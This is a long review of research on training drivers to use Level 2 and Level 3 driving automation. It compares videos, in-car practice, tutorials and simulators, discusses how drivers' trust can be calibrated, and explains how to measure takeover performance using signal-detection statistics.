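Drivers who had only watched a video made 71% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68% for those who had driven the car. The difference between video and car was not significant (p = 0.59), nor was the difference between watching and doing (p = 0.79). With groups of 15, the study could have missed a modest difference, but a large benefit from the car is unlikely because the video groups did slightly better.

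The work zone result is the most discouraging in the table. Half of these drivers had driven through a real work zone earlier the same day while a researcher explained why the system couldn't be trusted there. In the simulated work zone, 18 of those 30 switched the Level 2 system off, compared with 17 of the 30 who had learned from a screen.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that practice in the car may prepare drivers better for situations like those on the track, and that video may prepare them for a wider range. They call the evidence inconclusive, and their counts give little support to the suggestion about the car. On the sharp curve with the Level 2 system, 29 of 30 car-trained drivers decided correctly, compared with 23 of 30 video-trained drivers, but with cruise control on the sharp curve the figures were 18 and 19. The video groups did better in the tunnel, fog and rain, none of which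 was on the track. This fits the suggestion about video, but the differences were not significant.

Drivers' reactions depended far more on what they could see than on how they had learned. Only 10 of the 60 reacted when a vehicle ahead hid a lane line, which is a subtle cue on a road that otherwise looks normal, while 54 reacted in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic was also the only situation in which a system failed, as the cruise control didn't keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, which could stop suddenly.

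Even a correct decision did not always keep drivers safe. Eight crashed in the heavy traffic, although only six had decided wrongly, so at least two must have made the right decision too late. Another 12 crashed on the sharp curve with cruise control, five crashed in the work zone and three crashed elsewhere. Everyone had learned that day that these systems are unreliable on sharp curves, but many of those who crashed on the curve apparently didn't see it coming or expected the cruise control to slow down for it.

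Surprisingly, the drivers who had practised in the car responded more slowly at the limits of cruise control. They took 9.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for those who had watched from the passenger seat and 5.8 for those who had answered questions on a screen. Zhang and colleagues think that driving an unfamiliar car with unfamiliar systems may have left people with less attention for the lesson. The difference could also be due to chance, since much of it came from the sharp curve, where only eight of the practised drivers had decided correctly. Their times there varied so widely that one or two very slow drivers could have produced the gap.

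The test may also have understated the benefit of practice in the car. Practice on a track teaches people where the real buttons are and how the real steering feels, but a test in a simulator with different buttons can't measure that learning. No experiment has yet repeated this comparison with a test on the road.

### Earlier comparisons

Experiments from before 2025 are smaller, and some are more favourable to interactive training. *Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) compared three guides to a Level 3 car, using 30 participants with little or no experience of automated driving. Some had a written guide, some a video of the system in typical situations, and some an interactive guide for practising those situations. Everyone then took a written test and made two trips in a simulator.

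The written, video and interactive groups knew the basic facts about equally well. The video group did better than the written group on questions about how to do things. Both the video and interactive groups did better than the written group on questions about what Chen and colleagues call strategic knowledge, which roughly means knowing when and why to do those things.

The interactive guide also helped drivers at the wheel. When the car issued an unexpected takeover request, all three groups looked up about equally fast, but the interactive group was the first to respond with their hands. They also steered better than the written group after taking over, and watched the road more when the automation was less reliable.

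This is the clearest evidence that an interactive medium can improve driving, but each group had only about ten drivers, so the study needs repeating. The car also asked drivers to take over, so we can learn little from the result about failures that come without a warning. The interactive guide included practice as well as examples, so it is hard to say how much a quiz alone would have helped.

Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) found no clearly best method in *User Education in Automated Driving*. They gave 24 BMW employees a general description of a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Eight received only this description, eight also read a four-page manual, and eight also worked through a seven-question PowerPoint tutorial, all within ten minutes. The tutorial showed the dashboard, and drivers had to choose which button to press. After a wrong answer, the tutorial explained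 what would have happened and returned them to the question.

Both the manual and the tutorial improved drivers' understanding on some points. For example, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the Level 3 system would not switch on above 130 km/h, where 7 was correct. Those given only the general description averaged 4.0, no better than a guess, while the manual group averaged 6.3 and the tutorial group 6.1. The manual was better at teaching that Level 2 had no restrictions on where it worked. The tutorial seemed better at teaching that the car had to be well positioned in its lane before Level 3 would start, which one of the tutorial's seven questions covered.

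In the simulator, a researcher then asked the drivers to switch between levels of automation and rated how well they managed, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

| Change | General description | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.38 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

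The manual did best on one change and the tutorial on another, they tied on a third, and neither helped with the fourth. Each group had only eight people and a single researcher gave the ratings, so a repeat of the study could easily produce a different pattern. Forster and colleagues designed the study to compare each medium with the general description, not with the other. They suggest using both, with the manual first and questions afterwards.

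This experiment tested whether drivers could operate the controls, which is useful but much easier than noticing a limit. The manual also had an advantage over real ones because it was four pages long and drivers had to read it. Forster and colleagues note that a real manual can run to 500 pages and that fewer than half of owners read it.

Zhang and colleagues summarise several other comparisons, which point in different directions:

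- Koustanaï and colleagues (2012) taught people to use a collision warning. Those who practised in a simulator as well as reading the manual understood it better and drove more safely than those who only read.
- Singer and Jenness (2020) taught people to use Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system. Instruction in the car led to better use of the system than a manual or a video, but not to significantly greater knowledge.
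- Zahabi and colleagues (2020, 2021) compared a video with simulator practice and found no significant difference in knowledge. The video improved women's driving more, and the simulator improved men's.

Singer and Jenness's result fits the idea that time in a car mostly teaches people to work the controls. Researchers would need to replicate the difference between women and men before anyone designed separate courses based on it.

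### Why knowing more doesn't reliably mean driving better

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. Those marked "earlier" date from before 2025.

| Study | System | Groups | Drivers | Effect on knowledge | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment (2025) | Levels 1 and 2 | Basic video; with driver behaviour; with feedback | 60 | All improved, feedback most | No difference in decisions; steadier lane position with driver behaviour |
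| Zhang and colleagues, second experiment (2025) | Levels 1 and 2 | Video or car, each with watching or doing | 60 | All improved, car slightly more after adjustment | No difference in decisions |
| Chen and colleagues (2023, earlier) | Level 3 | Written, video and interactive guides | 30 | Video and interactive better than written, except on basic facts | Interactive best at unexpected takeovers |
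| Forster and colleagues (2019, earlier) | Levels 2 and 3 | General description, manual, tutorial | 24 | Manual and tutorial both better on some points | Both better at switching from manual driving to Level 2; neither better from Level 3 to Level 2; mixed on the other two changes |

Interactive lessons give drivers an advantage on a written test because the drivers have practised answering questions. The feedback group at Penn State had even practised on the actual test questions. A driver who reads a question about faded lane lines already knows that lane lines are the issue and only has to recall a fact. On the road, the driver first has to notice the lines among everything else, and most drivers failed at this step when a vehicle ahead hid one of the lines.

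People also apply a lesson more readily when the new situation resembles the one they learned it in. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain their results, and it also fits smaller details of the other experiments. Forster's tutorial worked best on the point that one of its questions covered. Drivers who used Chen's interactive guide practised typical situations and then met similar ones.

Resemblance alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, because the drivers who had been through a real work zone did not do well in the simulated one. The way they practised may explain why. They had already driven round the track without automation, so they probably knew where both limits were before they switched the system on. The researcher then explained each limit as they reached it, so they learned what to do in a work zone without having to spot one for themselves. The Massachusetts course built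 in PowerPoint, by contrast, made drivers decide for themselves when to switch the system off, and it improved their driving in a simulator even though they had trained only at a desk.

What the driver has to do in the lesson seems to matter more than how realistic the lesson looks. A passive ride in a real car can teach less about recognising trouble than a well-designed quiz. But a quiz doesn't guarantee good results, since the Southampton package included clips and questions and in the simulator was barely better than a manual.

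Another reason is that a written test asks dozens of questions in a few minutes, while a simulator session gives each driver perhaps nine decisions, several of which turn out to be too easy or too hard. When 54 of 60 drivers get one situation right and only 10 of 60 get another right, neither situation leaves much room for training to make a difference. Training may therefore have some effects on driving that are too small for the simulator sessions to detect.

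### What to choose for a buyer, a renter and a professional fleet

No experiment has compared complete courses for different kinds of customer, so these choices combine the evidence above with what is practical.

**Someone buying a car** has time to learn and will use the same system for years. The best value is an interactive tutorial about that car, completed at home before collecting it. It should show short clips of roads and ask the buyer to decide whether the system can handle each one before giving the answer. Feedback should explain each mistake, and later questions should use new scenes. Making the tutorial more like a game might also help. In Feinauer's driving simulator study of 65 people, a gamified course improved drivers' motivation, their mental models and how they relied on the automation.

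The dealer can then use the handover for what is hard to learn from a screen, such as finding the buttons, reading the dashboard and feeling how the car behaves when the driver takes the wheel. Twenty minutes on a quiet road is enough for that, and the salesperson shouldn't try to find the car's limits in traffic. If the car has Level 3 automation, the buyer should also practise a few takeovers, in a simulator if the dealer has one. The manual is still useful for looking things up, but nobody should rely on it for teaching.

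**Someone renting a car** may have ten minutes, an unfamiliar dashboard and a flight to recover from. Forster and colleagues suggest a short tutorial on a tablet or computer as part of the booking, and their own version shows that seven questions fit into ten minutes. A renter's tutorial should leave out most of the limits and concentrate on four things:

- whether the driver has to watch the road
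- how to switch the system off
- what a takeover request looks and sounds like, if the car issues one
- the two or three limits most likely on this trip, such as snow at a ski resort

Teaching the renter during the first drive takes no time at the counter, but Forster and colleagues object that long explanations would get in the way, since people switch the system on to be free of driving. Another problem at Level 2 is that the driver should be watching the road during the explanation. For a renter who skips the tutorial, the sensible advice is to leave the system off. They lose a little comfort by doing so, and a rental company can print this advice on the key tag.

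A professional fleet can require its drivers to attend training, usually runs many vehicles of the same type, and pays for the crashes. A simulator becomes affordable for a fleet because many drivers can share it, and it is the only medium in which they can safely experience a failure without a warning. A sensible order is the interactive tutorial, then a simulator session that includes such failures and takeovers, and finally a supervised drive in the actual vehicle.

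None of these experiments, however, shows that a simulator trains Level 2 drivers better than a good computer exercise. A fleet manager could start with the cheaper exercise, test the drivers on situations they haven't seen, and pay for simulator time only for the skills they still lack.

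## Setting how far drivers trust the car

Drivers who can spot worn lane markings and take over smoothly may still do neither because they expect the car to handle the situation. Any introduction to an automated car can change that expectation, even one meant only to explain the controls.

Trust is an attitude, roughly the driver's belief that the car will do what they need when something could go wrong. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour such as leaving the system on, looking away from the road or waiting before braking. People who trust a system more usually rely on it more.

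### Raising, lowering and calibrating trust

Suppose that Maria and Tom own the same Level 2 car. It steers well on a dry motorway with fresh markings and badly through road works where the old lines still show. Each of them rates, from 0 to 10, how sure they are that the car will steer correctly on each road. (The numbers are invented.)

| Driver | Dry motorway | Road works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
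| Maria, before any course | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Maria, after a course that only frightens her | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maria, after a course that calibrates her trust | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Tom, before any course | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tom, after a demonstration that only impresses him | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tom, after a course that calibrates his trust | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Raising Tom's trust gets him to use the system on the motorway, but it also makes him slower to take the wheel at the road works. Frightening Maria makes her safer at the road works but puts her off using the system everywhere else. Calibration moves the two ratings apart, so that each driver trusts the system more on the motorway than at the road works. Both must keep watching the road even at a rating of 9, because the car is still at Level 2.

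Maria's average is 5 after both the bad course and the good one, so a single trust score does not show the difference between them. The Southampton and Guangzhou researchers each reported trust as an overall score. The Southampton score fell after the online course, and the Guangzhou score did not differ between groups. Neither result shows whether the drivers' trust was better calibrated.

### What an introduction does before the first drive

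Körber, Baseler and Bengler tested the effect of an introduction in a 2018 simulator experiment that DeGuzman also describes. Forty people spent 17 minutes on a motorway in a Level 3 car. Some had received an introduction that played down the system's limits, making takeovers seem rare and not very serious. The others' introduction gave the limits more weight. Everyone had a secondary task between traffic situations, one of which required drivers to take over to avoid a stationary vehicle.

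The reassured drivers reported more trust and looked less at the road and more at the task. They took control an average of 1.15 seconds later, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

That is a large effect for a few words of introduction, but no group in the experiment heard a neutral introduction, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the reassurance and how much from the warnings. A designer whose course is already plain and factual can't assume that adding more warnings would prevent crashes.

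A system's name may have a similar effect. In their comparison of manuals, videos and in-car instruction, Singer and Jenness also varied how they presented the system. Some people read or heard optimistic materials about "AutonoDrive", and others more realistic ones about "DriveAssist". Both sets of materials included the limits. According to DeGuzman, the AutonoDrive group were more likely to expect the system to handle situations beyond its capabilities, and they drove with their hands off the wheel for longer. The name and the tone changed together, so either could be responsible. Still, a correct list of limits did not cancel out the effect of the optimistic presentation, which matters for dealers who give a sales talk just before the safety briefing.

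### How trust changes once people drive

Beggiato and Krems tracked drivers' trust in an experiment published in 2013, which Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes in detail. The car had only adaptive cruise control. The 51 participants were in three groups of 17, and each group read a different description of the same system. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

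| Description | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|
| Correct | Grew steadily |
| Idealised, leaving out problems that would occur | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Exaggerated, adding problems that never occurred | Started lower, then grew steadily |

A failure doesn't necessarily damage trust. Drivers who knew about the cruise control's problems beforehand could see them occur and still trust it more at the end than at the start, presumably because it behaved as they had expected. Drivers who had read the idealised description felt let down. A carmaker that hides the limits to win customers' confidence would gain a little trust at first, then lose more than it had gained.

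However, drivers can come to trust the car more than they should. A second measure in the experiment comes closer to showing calibration. Drivers had a visual search task throughout, and the researchers assumed that anyone who expected trouble would do less of it. Correctly informed drivers did less searching when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after the problem had surprised them once. That first surprise was harmless in the simulator but would be dangerous on the road.

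The exaggerated description seems harmless by comparison, but the evidence does not fully support the thesis's conclusion that more information is better in the long run. Drivers tended to forget the problems that never occurred, and were already less alert to them by the second drive. In the Tsukuba simulator, drivers given a full list of limits took over less well than those given a few examples. A long list may therefore be a poor way to teach takeovers, even if it does no lasting damage to trust.

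Beggiato and colleagues later tracked the same process on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015). They had 15 people read the owner's manual and then drive a car with adaptive cruise control ten times on one route. Trust followed the power law of learning, in which each repetition has less effect than the one before. It levelled off after the fifth drive, by which time the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours.

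A commuter could reach that point within a week or two of buying a car, so a course influences trust most if it comes before or during those first drives. But these drivers had learned to trust the system on one route. Limits they had read about but never met there tended to drop out of their mental models, so their trust might be misplaced on a first trip through the mountains.

Owners can also become more confident without learning much. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), as summarised by DeGuzman, questioned people who had recently bought cars with adaptive cruise control. After six months, the owners were significantly more confident that they knew its limits, but the improvement in their scores on a test of those limits was only marginally significant.

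How much drivers use a system is an imperfect measure of how much they trust it, but it needs no questionnaire. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, a University of Michigan study of 36 middle-aged and older drivers. Some drivers read owners' manuals, some studied a short illustrated summary on a tablet, and some practised in a simulator. Within a week, all of them drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways. The tablet group switched on adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often as the group that read manuals, and lane keeping assistance 1.40 times as often.

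Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of trust and appropriate reliance, and attribute the longer activations later in the drive to growing trust. But they did not ask drivers how much they trusted the systems. They also counted how often drivers pressed a button to turn the system on, which drivers can do again only after it has gone off. The tablet group may have been quicker to take over when the road required it, or may have experimented more. Without knowing the road conditions at each press, we cannot tell whether the extra use was wise.

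### Teaching the limits or the driver's responsibility

A course can try to keep drivers from trusting the car too much in two ways. Limit-focused training lists the situations a system cannot handle, such as a stationary vehicle ahead or a sharp curve. Responsibility-focused training stresses the driver's duty to watch and act, whatever the situation.

The second approach has practical advantages. Manuals contain more limits than most people can remember, and drivers forget the ones they don't encounter. Most training for private owners is also voluntary, so they are more likely to take a short course. DeGuzman also reports that, among surveyed North American drivers who had already used driver assistance, knowing more about its limits had no significant effect on how much they trusted it or intended to rely on it.

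DeGuzman then compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 62 drivers, some of whom had used driver assistance before. Each driver watched one of two training videos. Before and after the video, and again in a follow-up session, they watched 16 dashcam clips and described what they would do if adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance were both on. They would have needed to take over in half of the clips. They also rated their trust in the systems for each clip, which is more informative than one overall score.

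The analysis separated two things that a simple count of takeovers would mix up. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well drivers tell the clips that need a takeover from those that don't. Bias, written *c*, measures their general inclination, and a negative value means that they tend to take over whatever the road. If *H* is the share of necessary takeovers that a driver makes and *F* is the share of the other clips in which they take over needlessly, then:

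*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. A hypothetical example of a driver shows why the distinction matters.

| | Necessary takeovers | Needless takeovers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1.35 | 0 |
| After becoming warier of everything | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.15 | −0.58 |
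| After learning to tell the clips apart | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2.30 | 0 |

Some training merely lowers drivers' trust in the car, while other training matches that trust to what the car can handle. Both would appear to help if a researcher counted only necessary takeovers.

In the experiment, the two videos did not differ significantly in their effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell the clips apart. Drivers new to these systems improved and were still better at the follow-up, while experienced drivers did not improve. Both videos also made people more inclined to take over. The limit-focused video had a stronger effect at first and left its viewers with a clear bias towards taking over, but the two groups no longer differed at the follow-up.

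The trust ratings show both calibration and a general drop in trust. Trust fell clearly for clips that needed a takeover, as it should have, but it also fell for clips that the systems could handle. For the clips the systems could handle, the limit-focused group trusted the systems less than the responsibility-focused group did. However, this comparison combines all three sets of ratings, including the one from before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

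Listing the limits may also put newcomers off. Of the inexperienced drivers who watched the limit-focused video, 44% were less interested in using the systems afterwards, compared with 13% in each of the other three groups. Each group had about 15 people, so that is roughly seven people compared with two, and the association was not statistically significant. The interviews support it a little, since 15 people who watched the limit-focused video complained that there were too many limits. By the follow-up, some people who watched the responsibility-focused video had lost interest too.

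Neither video did much to reduce distraction. Before watching, 61% of drivers said they would be more likely to do a secondary task with the systems on than off. Afterwards, about half still said so.

The stronger case for responsibility-focused training comes from a simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024). One group learned about the car's limits, one learned about the driver's responsibility and one had no training. All three groups drove a Level 2 car that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road, while a secondary task competed for their attention. The training had covered some of the events they met but not others, and only some events required the driver to act. An attentive driver could anticipate the events from cues on the road.

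When there were no such cues, the responsibility-focused group looked at the secondary task for three seconds or longer less often than either of the other groups. DeGuzman and Donmez report that both this group and the drivers with no training took over sooner than the limit-focused group. The takeover result is therefore mainly evidence that the limit-focused training slowed people down. Only the result for long glances shows that responsibility-focused training was better than no training.

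As with the full list in the Tsukuba simulator, drivers may struggle to recall a long list, or may assume that anything missing from it is safe. But the finding conflicts with the study by Carney and colleagues, in which people trained from an owner's manual took control of their speed faster than people with no training, so one bad result for one video is not enough to reject all lessons on limits.

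The two videos differed less than their names suggest. After the online experiment, seven people in the responsibility-focused group said they would avoid distractions because of what they had learned about the sensors, such as their short range. That video evidently explained why the car can fail, without listing all the places where it might. In the simulator, responsibility-focused training helped more at the events it had covered, where drivers spent more of their time looking at the cues, so specific examples are still useful.

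A sensible course would open with the driver's duty and then show a few scenes. For a Level 2 car, the opening might be:

"You are driving, even when the car steers. It can miss things that you can see. If you would brake here without the system, brake now."

The last sentence is useful because it doesn't require drivers to judge the car. Zheng, Mason and colleagues (2023) tested something similar by adding material on the driver's role and responsibility to a basic course that already covered the limits of adaptive cruise control. DeGuzman reports that drivers given the extra material used the system for more of the drive, so telling drivers they are responsible doesn't necessarily discourage them from using it. The scenes that follow that sentence should come from roads the driver is likely to use.

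### Drivers who knew the limits and still crashed

Victor and colleagues (2018) provide the strongest evidence against relying on instruction. As DeGuzman recounts, they put people on a test track in a car that controlled its own speed and steering. The drivers had received classroom training on the system's limits, and the car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. They then approached a stationary inflatable car in their lane, which the cruise control could not handle. About 30% did not take over in time and hit the inflatable car.

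Inattention does not fully explain why drivers crash in Level 2 cars. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) note in *Do you trust me?* that research on Level 2 driving has generally found some drivers who hit an object while their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. In interviews after the test drive, many of Victor's drivers who had crashed said they had trusted the car or expected it to deal with the obstacle.

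A driver can know that the system has limits and still expect it to stop for the car in front. It is hard to discover in time that this expectation is wrong, because the driver can't tell whether the car will brake until it does. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes fairly gently, at 0.3 g, has to start about 106 metres before the obstacle. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 0.8 g, has to start reacting about 65 metres before it. The car covers the 41 metres between those points in about 1.7 seconds, so the driver has only that long to realise that it should have started braking and hasn't.

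A trainer could reply that the 30% figure doesn't show how many people would have crashed without the classroom lesson. Most of the drivers avoided the obstacle, and the lesson may have helped some of them do so.

There is also evidence that knowing a system's limits can help. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulator study of 26 drivers, including regular users of the system. The users' mental models influenced how they reacted when it failed, but the study found no effect of trust. Drivers who knew that cruise control might not respond to a stationary vehicle took over sooner when they met one. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust, and the collisions in Körber's experiment suggest there is one. A general trust rating may also fail to capture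 what a driver expects of the car at a particular moment.

The trainer's best reply is that a classroom lesson was the wrong kind of training. Drivers heard that the car might not brake, but their expectation was about what they saw through the windscreen. A simulator can show a stationary car in plain view, let the system drive into it and repeat the scene until the driver brakes without waiting. The Massachusetts course also had drivers learn from a mistake, but on an ordinary computer. Victor's result is not evidence for or against this kind of lesson. A designer would still have to show that the new habit lasts through several hours in a car that brakes properly.

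Until somebody does, it would be unwise to rely on drivers to compensate for a limit that engineers could remove. If nearly a third of drivers hit a stationary vehicle even after instruction, making the car brake for stationary vehicles is more useful than giving drivers more instruction about them.

### Building trust without showing failures

Too little trust can also cause problems. A Level 3 car may brake or swerve by itself to avoid an obstacle, and a driver who grabs the wheel halfway through can make things worse. Britten and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 15.7% to 25.5% of drivers intervened while the car was braking for a vehicle that had cut in, and some of these interventions caused collisions.

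In their own experiment, 36 people received an explanation of a real car's Level 2 and Level 3 modes, then drove it for about two hours on public roads and afterwards on a test track. On the track, the vehicle ahead moved aside or braked to reveal a cardboard box in the lane, and the car braked or swerved to avoid it. Of the 34 drivers with usable video, only two intervened. About a third reached for the wheel, but most of those let the car finish avoiding the box.

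Much like the drivers who crashed in Victor's experiment, these drivers let the car carry on towards an obstacle. That was right in the Virginia car but a serious mistake in Victor's, so drivers need to know their own car's level of automation before any lesson on trust makes sense. In the Virginia car, an experimenter in the back seat was secretly doing the steering. Participants may have trusted the car partly because they knew this person could take control in an emergency.

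A course for nervous drivers therefore has good reason to raise trust, but it can do so in a way that leaves them less safe. At the University of Pennsylvania, Qiao, Loeb and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Right*, built a simulator to help the public understand automated vehicles and trust them. Their 28 participants, with an average age of 25, drove through five scenes themselves and after each one watched the automation handle it:

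- following a vehicle that keeps stopping suddenly
- getting past an illegally stopped vehicle at night
- braking for a jaywalking pedestrian in rain and fog
- driving through busy city traffic
- parking in a car park

The automation succeeded every time. Afterwards, participants saw automated vehicles as less risky and more useful. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the simulator works, and suggest that carmakers and policymakers build on it.

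It succeeds in its aim of winning acceptance. But none of the scenes showed people a situation that the automation could not handle, so they could not learn when to stop trusting it. The questionnaire could not detect this problem. It counted agreement that automated vehicles are "free of error" as a favourable view of the technology, so a driver whose trust had become better calibrated would have scored worse on that item.

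The software came from Level 4 systems, which do not depend on a person to take over, so this course would probably do little harm to robotaxi passengers. It might harm buyers of Level 2 cars, because someone who has watched a simulated car brake for a pedestrian in fog could reasonably expect their own car to do the same, although even BMW's Level 3 system did not operate in rain.

The same equipment could have shown failures. Qiao and colleagues cite tests of an earlier version of one of their driving programs, in which some simulated runs ended unsafely. When researchers repeated the unsafe runs with a real car on a track, 62.5% were unsafe there too. A sixth scene could have shown one of those runs.

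Beggiato and Krems's results suggest that such a scene would not undo the gain in trust, because drivers who knew about problems in advance trusted the system more with each drive. For someone like Tom, the course could begin with several roads that his car handles well and finish with the road works. Maria should probably see the road works first, and be at the wheel when the car follows the wrong line. Both should then predict what the car will do on a mixture of roads and rate their trust in it on each one, so that the trainer can see whether their trust now differs more from road to road or has only risen or fallen overall.

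## Testing whether the training worked

Fewer crashes on the road would be the surest evidence that a course makes drivers safer, but crashes are too rare for this to be a practical test. Researchers usually put drivers in a simulator instead and measure something they expect to matter for safety. Some of these measures are much better substitutes for crash data than others.

### Six measures, from least to most useful

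| Measure | What the researcher records | How a driver can do well and still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | Answers to questions about the system | Knows a limit but doesn't notice it on the road |
| First glance | Seconds until the driver looks at the road or mirrors | Looks without understanding the scene |
| Takeover time | Seconds until the first deliberate braking or steering | Turns the wheel before checking the mirrors |
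| Quality of control | Lane position, steering, braking and distance from other vehicles | Smoothly carries out the wrong manoeuvre |
| Correct decisions | Whether the driver takes over when necessary and otherwise leaves the system on | Decides correctly, but too late |
| Collisions | Whether the car hits anything | Swerves into a lane that happens to be empty |

Knowledge scores are easy to collect, but at Penn State feedback raised drivers' scores without improving their decisions at the wheel. Asking drivers to rate their own awareness is no better a test. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to both fairly predictable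 hazards, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

A driver's quick first glance shows little more than that they have noticed the takeover request. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and concluded that drivers first act intuitively, before they fully understand the situation. Where drivers look over a longer period can be more informative. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, describe an experiment that sorted drivers into risk groups by how they watched the road. The high-risk drivers collided in 45.0% of cases and the low-risk drivers in 15.2%.

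### What can go wrong with takeover times

Researchers differ on when a takeover ends, which affects the takeover times they report. In the studies Cao and colleagues reviewed, some researchers stopped the clock when the driver had turned the steering wheel by 0.25 degrees, and others waited for 10 degrees. If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 10 degrees per second, those two points are 0.975 seconds apart. That difference is larger than the reduction in takeover time from the Guangzhou lessons, so a designer should check the definitions before comparing a course's takeover times with those from another experiment.

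Choosing when to start timing is harder if the car fails without alerting the driver. According to Soares and colleagues, researchers then usually start when the hazard first becomes visible or the car first behaves oddly. If lane markings fade gradually, someone has to decide which faded line counts as the first cue, and should do so before seeing any results.

Drivers who never take over cause a worse problem, because they have no takeover time to include in the average. For example, 15 of 20 untrained drivers might take over after an average of 3 seconds, while the other five do nothing. With training, the 15 might still average 3 seconds and the other five take over after 6. The average would rise to 3.75 seconds, so the course would appear to have slowed drivers down even though it got five more of them to take over. Reporting the share of drivers who took over in time avoids this mistake.

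A fast takeover can also be a bad one. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers given five seconds to take over did so after an average of 2.10 seconds, compared with 2.89 seconds for those given seven. Gold's team still recommended at least seven seconds. Drivers under time pressure react sooner but tend to overreact, for example by braking or steering too hard. A course that teaches people to grab the wheel when the chime sounds could have the same effect, and a researcher who measured only takeover time would wrongly conclude that the course had worked.

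### Judging control and counting crashes

Measuring quality as well as speed therefore seems essential, but many researchers don't do it. Cao and colleagues read 107 papers in full and excluded 21 because they had no objective measure of takeover quality. Among the 71 papers they kept, the most common measure was how much the car wandered within its lane, which 19 papers reported. Another 17 reported the minimum time to collision, meaning the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if both had kept their speed. A car closing on a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds.

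A longer minimum time to collision is generally safer, but drivers can achieve it by braking abruptly, as Liang and colleagues point out. They are mainly concerned about comfort, but abrupt braking could also endanger a driver following closely behind. Researchers should therefore report the hardest braking alongside the time to collision, and check whether the driver looked before changing lanes.

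Only eight of the 36 simulator studies in Soares and colleagues' review reported whether drivers crashed, and four of those recorded no crashes. In the other four, crash rates went as high as 60%. If nobody crashes in a test, crash counts can't show whether the training worked. The crash rate depends heavily on how much time drivers have to take over. In one of the reviewed experiments, the chance of a crash was close to zero when they had more than ten seconds. A designer who wants to count crashes has to make the test hard enough that some untrained drivers crash.

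### Counting needless interventions

A test of whether a course has taught people to recognise trouble needs normal scenes as well as abnormal ones. In a normal scene, the right response is to leave the system on.

DeGuzman compared the two training videos using signal detection measures, which combine the results from normal and abnormal scenes. A hit is a takeover in an abnormal scene, and a false alarm is a takeover in a normal one. As before, sensitivity (*d′*) is *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), and bias (the criterion, *c*) is −[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)] ÷ 2.

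Here is an invented test with 20 abnormal and 20 normal scenes.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After course A | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After course B | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

Before training, the hit rate is 50% (*z* = 0) and the false alarm rate is 20% (*z* = −0.84). Subtracting the second *z* from the first gives a *d′* of 0.84. After course A, the rates are 80% and 50%, so *d′* is still 0.84 (0.84 − 0). Drivers intervene more readily but are no better at recognising trouble. After course B, the rates are 70% and 15%, so *d′* rises to 1.56 (0.52 − (−1.04)), which means drivers are better at recognising trouble.

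Course A has more hits than course B, 16 to 14, but its drivers would also take over needlessly far more often on the road, where normal situations vastly outnumber abnormal ones. If an hour's drive contained 200 situations that might make a driver hesitate and the car could handle nearly all of them, a driver from course A would take over needlessly about 100 times, compared with about 30 for a driver from course B. Most drivers from course A would probably soon stop using the system or intervene less readily, which would eliminate the extra hits.

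Course A still has some value at Level 2, but a designer can make drivers more cautious with a single sentence, such as "if in doubt, take over". Engineers face the same trade-off when they set up automatic emergency braking. As *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) explains, a less sensitive system misses more threats and a more sensitive one raises more false alarms.

A few practical rules make the calculation more reliable:

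- Set a deadline for each abnormal scene, such as the moment the car leaves its lane. A takeover after the deadline is a miss.
- Make some normal scenes look difficult, unlike those in the Massachusetts test.
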